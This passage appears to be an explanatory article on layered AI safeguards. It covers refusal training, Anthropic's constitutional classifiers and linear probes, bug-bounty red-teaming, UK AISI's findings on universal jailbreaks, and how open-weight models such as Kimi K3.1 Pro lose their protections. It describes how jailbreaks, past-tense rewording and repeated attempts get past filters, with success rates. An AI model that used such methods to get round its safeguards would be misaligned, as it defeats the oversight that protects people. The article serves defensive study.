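$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{model fails})\times P(\text{filter fails}\mid\text{model fails})$$

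The last term covers only the requests that the model would answer. A filter's average performance over all harmful requests can be a poor estimate of that term, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter.

In their past-tense study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's filters in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. If a model answers 80% of past-tense requests, about 58% (0.8 × 0.73) would get past both the filters and the model. Someone who knew only the block rate for direct requests would expect about 18% (0.8 × 0.22).

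This is an illustration, not a measured joint rate. The 27% covers all the past-tense requests, including those the models would have refused anyway, and the filter may do better or worse on the rest. The researchers had no access to the filters and did not try to get around them.

Repeated attempts make both refusals and filters less effective. If a filter had an independent 78% chance of blocking each attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once, though real filters are much less random.

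Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, measured the layers together in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They sampled prompts from people who had been trying to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent those prompts to versions of the model with different amounts of protection. The last column, calculated from their rounded figures, is the conditional probability in the formula.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Share of remaining attacks that got past the added layer |
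|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | |
| Refusal training | 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% | 14% |
| Refusal training, request classifier and answer classifier | 0.5% | 25% |

The request classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that refusal training missed, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Refusal training contributed surprisingly little, but these prompts came from determined attackers. It would do much better on direct requests. The 16% in the top row is low for an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers often changed the meaning of the question.

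### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each harmful and harmless category. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreaks to them, and adds new attacks written by a model. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for people to label examples.

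Classifiers are also trained on examples, so they could have gaps like those in refusal training. But a classifier doesn't have to follow instructions or please the user, so it lacks some of the competing objectives that lead a chat model to comply with requests it should refuse. Its developer can also generate very large amounts of training data on a narrow subject, and Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers became more robust with more data and more ways of varying it.

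The answer classifier has to decide before it has the whole answer. After each word fragment *k*, it estimates the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that the complete answer will be harmful. Training reduces the sum of its errors over all *T* fragments,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}(y,p_k)$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and 𝓛 is large when the estimate is far from *y*. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

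### What did 3,000 hours of attacks test?

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that range.

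None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five, and the most successful attacker answered six across all their reports. Some of the higher scores overstate the danger, because the attackers found it easier to exploit the automatic grading than to defeat the classifiers.

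Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong. If a project has ten steps and an attacker gets a detailed answer to each with a probability of 0.6, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find a missing step elsewhere. It simplifies their model by leaving out partial answers.

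The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which would have made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests, jailbreaks left out of its training succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. When the rules also covered the other kinds of weapon, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

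The attackers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a different version, which refused less traffic and which nobody had attacked in the same way.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed much of this by having people attack each version they built, including the one they recommend for real use. Their main change is a classifier that judges an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This made the system more robust but required 50% more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one usually just leads to an extra check.

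In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that for one open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

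Training a probe to judge unfinished answers has a complication. A harmful and a harmless answer may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score halfway between them, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position *k* in the text a weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where *z<sub>k</sub>* is the probe's score, averaged over the last few fragments, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with low scores count for very little, so a harmless opening can keep its low score. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which makes sense because one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

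The table compares the four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

| System | Attempts by attackers | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
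| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the new design needs much less computation. Its final version uses nearly 30 times less than the older design. The researchers' headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares the final version with their own most computationally demanding one. If the older design added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%.

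Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or training data.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and none that got answers to all eight questions. But if this version were only as robust as the two-stage system before it, there would still be about a 50% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Even at the older design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The systems are also hard to compare because they protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through the project.

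#### Why combine a probe with a classifier?

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and using both let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Combining two separate classifiers helped only a little. In the formula, the probability that one layer fails when the other has failed matters more than how well each works alone.

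The probe's results also bear on whether jailbroken models fail to recognise harm. Used alone on the same exchanges, the best probe let only about 1.4% of attacks succeed. So in most of these jailbreaks, the model's activations contained a usable sign of harm at some point, even though the model answered. The probe can use signs that appear late in an answer, so this doesn't show that they were present when the model began to answer instead of refusing.

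### How much effort does a universal jailbreak take?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The roughly 40-fold rise in effort that Davies described comes from two tests on biological misuse, in which UK AISI's experts attacked leading systems released six months apart. They took ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak against the earlier system, and seven hours to invent a new one for the later system. Much of the difference may therefore depend on whether the developer had blocked known attacks. UK AISI expects a beginner would take far longer than its experts.

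The 40-fold increase comes from two tests of two unnamed systems, so it isn't an industry average. UK AISI credits several changes at once, including training models to reason about safety rules, classifiers like Anthropic's and faster fixing of reported jailbreaks. It found much less progress at some companies and on most subjects other than biology, partly because a classifier built for biological weapons doesn't block requests for help with fraud. Subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to protect, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people.

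FAR.AI's cost estimates of July 2026 still showed large differences between companies. Zhu and colleagues report that strong automated attacks have still got past deployed classifiers. The jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak can cause, may be small for the most capable models.

UK AISI argues that safeguards are worth having even if they fail in the end. Models with a given ability quickly become cheaper to build, so others will eventually have the same ability without the safeguards. Until then, strong safeguards on the best models give governments and companies time to prepare. The value of that time depends on how far behind the models without safeguards are.

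### When anyone can download the model

Most of these layers work only while the developer runs the model. A filter is a separate program on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. The developer also has no account to ban and can't repair or recall copies that people already have. Refusal training comes with the parameters, but UK AISI notes that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

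The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attack a simulated network. Kimi K3 was clearly less capable than the best American models, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with their 28.5. But to measure this, the testers had to switch off the American models' outer safeguards, which the public can't do.

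Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Moonshot's next model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, but one simple attack on the model raised that rate to as much as 99.4%. With a closed model, the developer could put a filter behind the refusal or block the attack the next day.

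### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Teaching a model something it never learned is harder than removing a filter. UK AISI has seen early evidence that leaving some harmful sources out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills without harming useful ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective this can be.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October 2026, and published the parameters in November. Constantin (2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

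| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released version still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the share of tasks solved by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

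One likely reason is that hacking relies on skills a good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes and testing a fix. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, a good deal of it in coding. The cuts therefore probably affected only the added training and left whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Removing material might work better if the subject overlapped less with ordinary work, or if a developer did it from the start.

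Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. The released version does score below DeepSeek's on Moonshot's own test. The cuts therefore do very little to hinder hackers, who can already download a higher-scoring model for free.

On broader tests, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked three simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No earlier open-weight model, meaning one that people can download, had reached that level. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest network in the test.
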